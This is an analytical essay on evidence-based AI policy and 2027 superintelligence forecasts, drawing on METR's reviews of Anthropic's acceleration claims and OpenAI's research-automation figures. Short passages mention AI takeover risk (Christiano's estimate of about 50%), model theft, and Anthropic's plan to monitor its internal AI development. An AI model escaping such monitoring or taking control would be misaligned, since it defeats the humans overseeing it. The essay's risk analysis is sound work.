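Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. There will always be less evidence for risks that are new or that companies have no reason to study. Casper and his colleagues also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. This history shows that calling for more research can itself be a policy that benefits some people and harms others, though it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling.

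Their solution is to make gathering evidence the first aim of regulation, and they list fifteen ways to do it, such as requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that evidence should shape policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging testing before release and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws.

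The cost-loss rule shows the appeal of testing an AI system before deciding whether to restrict it. Suppose a restriction on a new kind of system would cost $10 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if the system is dangerous. The restriction is worth imposing if the probability of danger is above 10%. A government that puts the probability at 8% would therefore do nothing and accept an expected loss of $8 billion. But suppose a $500 million test would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. The government could run the test and restrict the system only if the system fails, at an expected cost of $0.5 billion + 0.08 × $10 billion, or $1.3 billion.

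In this example the test is worth running at any probability between about 0.6% and 95%. Someone who thinks the danger is remote and someone who thinks it is nearly certain should both want the test, although they disagree completely about the restriction. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which narrows the range. They also take time, and a government that has to act within a month may not be able to run one. Nor is a test worth running if nobody would act on a bad result, because it couldn't change the decision.

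### Policies for more than one forecast

Gathering evidence is one policy that people with different forecasts can support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for several others in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. They think too few people do both. In their view, many AI executives treat the obstacles as irrelevant because superintelligence will remove them, and some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption. People at the other extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

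Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave well is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people simply conclude from the delay that AI won't change much. Faster trials would be valuable whether AI produces many promising drugs in 2027 or in 2040, so a government can start working on them before anyone knows the date. The same is true of many defences against cyberattacks, which are useful against both criminals with today's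 tools and more capable AI.

A policy that is worthwhile on every forecast isn't always the best one. Suppose resilience costs 1 unit and saves 3 if AI progress is fast and 2 if it is slow. It is worth having whatever the probabilities. A second measure also costs 1 but saves 10 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, so it is worth having only if the chance of fast progress is above 10%. If that chance is 50%, the expected net benefit is 1.5 for resilience and 4 for the second measure. A government that chose only policies everyone could accept would miss the better one. Kapoor and colleagues' proposals therefore reduce the need for a forecast but don't remove it. Rebuilding institutions is also slow, which is a weakness if the shortest forecasts are right.

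Another reason they are cautious about those forecasts is that they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Most evidence that AI will soon automate its own development comes from checkable tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

METR found a similar gap when it added open-ended tasks to its tests, so the evidence doesn't rest on one experiment. How much the gap should lower a forecast depends on whether it will last, and a few rejected papers can't show that. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, which is the right way to find out. Until then, the gap matters most for decisions with a high bar. A company needs to know that AI can do the open-ended part of its researchers' work before deciding to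 do without them, but not before deciding whether to monitor its AI agents.

People who dislike all catastrophe forecasts can also support precautions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses talk of machines acting on their own motives, but accepts that software without motives can do terrible damage. It argues for tracing how a disaster would happen, and predicts that the useful remedies will be closer at hand and less sweeping than either side in the debate expects.

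### Checking a company's safety claims

A bar is useful only if somebody checks whether the evidence reaches it. METR has done this with one of the regular reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its own models. In that report, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

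Most of the tests Anthropic had relied on had become too easy to be informative, so its case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it, their answers couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

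Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the others in the same way. METR saw no sign that anyone had pressed the five to change their answers, but following up only on the alarming answers can only make the result less alarming. Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the original question.

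METR also questioned the steps from the survey to the conclusion. AI could greatly speed up AI research while humans still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument.

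METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. This is a good example of judging whether a claim is true separately from how well it was supported. The distinction will matter when a company assesses a model it hasn't released, because outsiders won't have months of public use to rely on. METR suggested adding a survey answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, which would at least let a survey reach Anthropic's bar.

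Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to meet the threshold is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two.

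METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

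These judgements are consistent. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low. The central estimate of 1.97 is so close to 2 that it hardly helps settle whether the threshold was crossed. If its typical error is 0.3 in either direction, there is about a 46% chance that the real factor was above 2. A researcher who believed that would lean only slightly towards "not crossed", and the threshold's other conditions would make a crossing somewhat less likely still.

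Whether a 46% probability is enough depends on what the threshold triggers. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If being late with these measures is nine times as bad as being early, the company should have them in place once the probability exceeds 10%. In that case 46% is more than enough, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't affect the decision.

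Anthropic's policy allows for this, since the threshold also counts as met if the company expects the doubling but hasn't observed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner gives a good reason for relying on expectations, which is that by the time test results show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

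Judgements based on expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR's access has grown since the spring, but so has the amount it can't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of a different part of the August report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing the details would help other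 companies go faster.

Even people at METR read the public rules differently. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She was judging from the autumn's evidence rather than July's, which may explain why she and her colleagues disagree. Anthropic's filing doesn't settle the matter, because it includes no probability, doesn't identify the future models and gives no estimate of how much acceleration the company expects from them. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic acted on a 20% or a 90% chance of a doubling.

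## Applying the steps to the claim that superintelligence will arrive in 2027

After METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence earlier, some to 2027. They based their new dates on a model of how research works, METR's new evidence and trends in Anthropic's data. A reader has to examine these separately, because METR could be right about Anthropic while the model or the trends are wrong.

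### What the forecasters are claiming

Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

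A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would beat experts at AI research, among other tasks, so nobody should think it more likely to arrive by a given date than a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. She must then think that if the first arrives in 2027, there is a 71% chance (50/70) that AI will also overtake experts in law, medicine and everything else before the year ends. That is a forecast of an intelligence explosion, which someone could reject while accepting her date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

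Other forecasters give different dates. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

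Patel also brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Those are odds of more than 1:1 and about 1:4, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 could move Erdil to even odds. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. People can therefore expect very different things even when they roughly agree on the chance of an early arrival.

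### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

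The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

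The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If Anthropic's real pace before October 2025 was 20% faster than its scores imply, the acceleration is 1.6, not 1.9.

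Recent models that Anthropic hasn't released also have a large effect on METR's figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

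METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If the total acceleration was only 1.4 times, the same share means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3 times its earlier level.

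In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

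Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a 2026 research note, Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

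Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, outsiders have to treat METR's conclusion partly as testimony and ask how likely METR would be to reach it if it were false. The testimony is stronger because METR is independent, saw the redacted material and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Disagreement among METR's staff about the result weakens the testimony, as does METR's statement that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

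### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has several steps, and they rest on different grounds:

| Step | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress has sped up | About 2× | Estimate from METR's study |
| Algorithms must have improved by more than that | 2–3× as fast | Deduction from the definition of effective compute, with an estimated input |
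| Researchers' labour must have risen by more again | 4–9× | Deduction from an assumed model |
| New ideas are now harder to find | About 10× | Rough estimate |
| The speed-up keeps feeding on itself | Superintelligence within a year | Extrapolation |

If training computation is growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration in effective compute. Suppose they used to provide a share s of the growth, measured in logarithms, and overall growth is now m times as fast. Algorithms must then be improving

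1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast as before. When m is 2, this gives 2.5 if algorithms provided two-thirds of the earlier growth and 3 if they provided half. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter about equally. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computation. If computation doesn't change, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

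Both deductions are valid, but the result depends heavily on their inputs. If algorithms provided half of the earlier growth, an acceleration of 1.3, METR's low figure, requires 2.6 times the labour, while an acceleration of 3, its high figure, requires 25 times. The assumption of equal importance, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5, matters just as much. With an exponent of 0.7, the range of 4–9 becomes 2.7–4.8, and with an exponent of 0.3 it becomes 10–39.

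The highest of those figures comes from the model in which labour matters least. A very large labour speed-up can therefore be a sign that computation is limiting research, in which case further increases in labour should help less. People who quote "ten times the labour" as a reason to expect an explosion overlook this.

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She describes this as very uncertain. She uses "ten times the labour" to mean that each researcher in effect has ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many researchers. She notes that the result is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12, but that figure comes from polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

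Even a fourfold labour speed-up would still be important. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had said that a real fourfold gain would lead him to make a large cut to his forecasts. If he accepted METR's estimate and Cotra's model, he would have to make much of that cut.

### What compounding requires

Getting from faster researchers to superintelligence within a year requires the pace to keep rising. A simplified example, which isn't Cotra's own model, shows how much. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the old rate, and the pace is now twice the old one:

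| Progress needed before each further doubling of the pace, in years at the old rate | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The pace never doubles again | 60 months |
| Two years every time | 23 months |
| One year, then two, then four, and so on | 20 months |
| One year every time | 12 months |

In the last row, the pace doubles after six months, again after three more, and so on. More than six of the ten years of progress therefore come in the final month. The past year is closer to the second row, because the pace roughly doubled while Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate. If AI's contribution was small until spring 2026 and grew quickly afterwards, the last row is more plausible. So whether the ten years of progress take 12 months or 23 depends on when AI's contribution grew during a single year at one company, and the figure of ten years is a guess.

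### Six methods and two sources

In its November update, the AI Futures Project estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in six ways:

| Method | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extend the staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 | Anthropic's staff polls |
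| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
| Extend AI's contribution to research per point on the index | July or December 2027 | The recent acceleration and, for December, the staff polls |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that software progress can accelerate without more chips |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

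Most of these six dates fall within a few months of one another, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them use either METR's estimate or information that Anthropic collected about itself. A mistake in METR's estimate would affect several dates at once. Benjamin Todd separately extended Anthropic's automation graph and also got nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but this agreement shows only that two people read the same graph in the same way.

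In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. That condition is most of what skeptics doubt, so the model can't help show that an intelligence explosion will happen, though it can help estimate when one would.

The full model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings, needs more attention because it surprised its makers. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and the median date in those is February 2027.

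This procedure would be right if the model were sound and METR's figure were certain. But a result that was so unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model and thought there was a 20% chance that it left out something important. Suppose also that a speed-up of this size had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The probability that the model was sound and the speed-up happened is 0.8 × 0.04, or 3.2%. The probability that the model left something out and the speed-up happened is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The reader's confidence in the model should therefore fall from 80% to 3.2 / 7.2, or 44%. Whatever the model left out might imply an even earlier date, or it might be a gain that companies can't repeat.

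The surprise is also a reason to doubt the measurement. A reader who fully trusted the old model would start with a 4% chance that AI's contribution was really that large. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting such a figure if it was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 7, so the reader should move only to 23%. A reader who started at 20% would move to 64%. Keeping only the futures that match the measurement skips this step and treats 1.7 as known.

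Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also tried keeping only futures in which the speed-up from AI was 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, which gave later dates. Very different curves fit those two points. If the speed-up grows by 0.5 every six months, it reaches 2.7 in November 2027. If the part above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the speed-up reaches 9.6 by then.

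The group's update is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but its forecasts are more cautious than its title. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform experts before 2028, and any figure in that range below 50% means it probably won't.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that people should distinguish the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He thinks METR's study supports the first strongly but the second only moderately.

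Without more chips, progress accelerates only if a feedback loop is strong enough. More capable AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI. Suppose each extra point on the index raises research labour by 9%, while the next point takes 3% more effort than the last. In Cotra's model, effort depends on the square root of labour, so it rises by 4.4%. That is more than the 3% needed, so progress speeds up. If computation matters more and labour has an exponent of only 0.25, effort rises by 2.2% and progress slows down.

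Davidson now thinks the first link, from capability to labour, is much stronger than he previously thought. He reads METR's study as showing that labour increased a great deal while the index rose only by an amount that used to take about two years.

He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour produces much extra effort. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless without such growth. But a shortage of computation could still stop the pace from rising beyond several times today's level, and Anthropic hasn't come close enough to that level to test this. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers might run out of improvements if the runs stopped growing.

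METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. This would be stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion if METR had been confident, but its understanding changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects that tasks that are hard to automate could slow research as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computation could become a greater constraint.

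Davidson slightly raised his estimate of the last link, from effort to capability, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 apparently had causes other than AI, which suggests that progress had become easier. He adds that, unless hiring or computation for experiments also sped up, anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise this estimate more, since something else must have caused it.

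Overall, he thinks an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could still go either way". That seems the better reading of the evidence, because METR measured how much faster Anthropic has become, but an explosion depends on how the loop behaves at paces no company has reached.

### Slower progress at OpenAI

If AI research is starting to accelerate by itself, other leading companies should see it too. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than their March rate on tasks half as long.

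This is fast growth from a low level. On METR's tidier tasks, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours by April, while in October OpenAI's agents still completed less than 50% of real tasks that take two to four hours. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If the researchers gave them harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the improvement.

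The agents' success also varied by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to only 25% at writing code for running finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one specialist in pretraining said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

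OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In Cotra's model, a team that loses 30% of its computation does equally well only if the agents multiply its labour by about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). The answer about staff implies a multiplier of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6), and both figures are far below ten.

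Multiplying labour by 1.4 to 1.7 would make algorithms improve only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms provide half of all growth, overall progress would speed up by 10–15%. OpenAI's measurement of its progress is similar. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the index since August 2025, 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

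That comparison probably understates the acceleration, because the two periods overlap. Suppose the pace was 12 points a year until August 2025 and 16.4 afterwards. The average for the whole period up to November 2026 would be 14.9. The later pace would be only 10% above that average but 37% above the earlier pace, which is still well short of double.

Anthropic may be ahead, its baseline may have been too low, as METR suggested, or OpenAI's staff may undervalue their agents. Asking people to imagine losing a tool isn't a reliable way to measure what it contributes, and neither is an informal poll in which they say it makes them 12 times as productive. Until someone applies the same method to both companies, OpenAI's figures are a good reason to give less weight to the highest estimates from Anthropic.

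OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, but the company met its previous target of creating an automated research "intern" by September 2026.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its models after pretraining, and these figures appear to show a much larger acceleration. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before.

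The factor of seven is so large partly because the loss had hardly moved before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through training after pretraining. The loss did not reflect most of that progress, so comparing 2026 with those years exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up.

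The measurement may also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the graph corrects for this. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the fall but considers it possible.

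Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused most of it. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Research also seems to have caused an earlier acceleration, when companies learned to train models that reason before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of that acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it tested.

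The cause of an acceleration in AI progress matters less for a forecast that AI will automate research than for a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Any acceleration brings automated research closer. But one caused by a new training method or a large investment will fade unless companies find another, whereas one caused by AI doing the research could sustain itself.

### Estimating the probability

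The forecast can be split into a few questions that people can answer separately. The table shows how three readers might answer them, assuming that no one deliberately slows AI development:

| | Sceptical | Intermediate | Convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR is about right about AI's contribution | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if so | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| The same if not | 5% | 15% | 25% |
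| **Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027** | **17%** | **45%** | **72%** |
| Superintelligence by then, if the researcher has arrived | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| **Superintelligence by the end of 2027** | **3%** | **16%** | **39%** |

The inputs are judgements, and the intermediate ones seem the most defensible. METR saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic, so the odds that it is about right should be better than even, but not much better, given the figure of 1.4 for all developers and the results from OpenAI. The second row uses 65%, far less than the group's adjusted model would give, because the model had just failed badly. The 35% in the fifth row allows for Davidson's doubts about the loop and for how little of 2027 might remain once the researcher arrived.

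The intermediate reader's 45% for a Superhuman AI Researcher is close to Mowshowitz's estimate of somewhat under 50%. The 16% for superintelligence is about half of Christiano's 1 in 3, though his year ends slightly earlier. If this reader also gives a deliberate slowdown a 20% chance, and superintelligence a 2% chance if there is one, the overall chance of superintelligence falls to about 13%.

### Deciding what to say and do

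No reader in the table should assert that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, since even the convinced reader thinks it probably won't. The convinced reader can say that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely, and the intermediate reader can say that one has slightly less than an even chance if nobody slows down. The sceptic can say that probably neither will happen, but not that the idea is absurd. In thezvi, Mowshowitz worries that people are starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility, and the estimates above support him.

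Precautions need a much lower probability. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be about 50% likely if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. If we apply that figure to the table, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 followed by a takeover is about 1.7% for the sceptic, 8% for the intermediate reader and 20% for the convinced one. By the cost-loss rule, all three should support a precaution that is worth taking when that chance is above 1%, such as better protection against the theft of models. Only the convinced reader should support one that needs a chance above 10%. A sceptic who thinks a takeover is less likely than Christiano does would get a lower figure.

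In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should probably slow down now. He thinks their security is currently too weak for them to stop safely later, because if they built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, someone would probably steal the system or the method for making it. Slowing down now would give them time to make a later stop possible. This reasoning holds even if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in 2027. It is a strong argument for improving security immediately, but a weaker one for a general slowdown, which has larger downsides and benefits that depend on which companies and countries take part.

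Mowshowitz recommends making plans that work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. A government could speed up its work on AI security without cancelling programmes that will take until 2032. A student who gives superintelligence a 16% chance by the end of 2027 shouldn't drop out of a degree that will be valuable in the other 84% of cases.

### What to look for in 2027

New benchmark records will do little to show who is right, because both sides expect them. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so even these impressive achievements wouldn't be evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast over his.

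A repeat of METR's study would be more useful, though probably not before the autumn. If AI's contribution grows in a straight line from its estimated levels in May and November 2026, AI will be speeding up progress by a factor of 2.2 in May 2027. On the steeper curve, the factor will be about 3.5. With margins of error like those in METR's study, the two results would overlap. By November 2027 the factors would be 2.7 and 9.6, which would be easy to tell apart.

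Tracking labour and progress together would be the most informative. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive again, by some better measure than a poll, Cotra's model implies that algorithms should improve about twice as fast as they do now, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. If the pace of progress barely changed, computation would probably be the bottleneck, and the estimated probability of superintelligence in 2027 should fall even though AI researchers were improving quickly.

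OpenAI's next reports could also shift the estimate. If its staff start crediting AI with most of the core ideas in a new model, or its agents become reliable at the kinds of work where they now fail three-quarters of the time, that would be strong evidence for early automation. A rise from 46% to 60% on short tasks would be much weaker evidence, because someone who expects automation in the 2030s would also predict that rise.

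The forecasts have different deadlines. The AI Futures Project's adjusted model puts more than half of its probability before March 2027, so if that spring passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would count heavily against that model but only slightly against the methods that point to the end of the year. If companies or governments agree to slow down in the meantime, forecasters should record when the slowdown began and how much it restricted AI development. Otherwise, both sides could claim in January 2028 that they were right.
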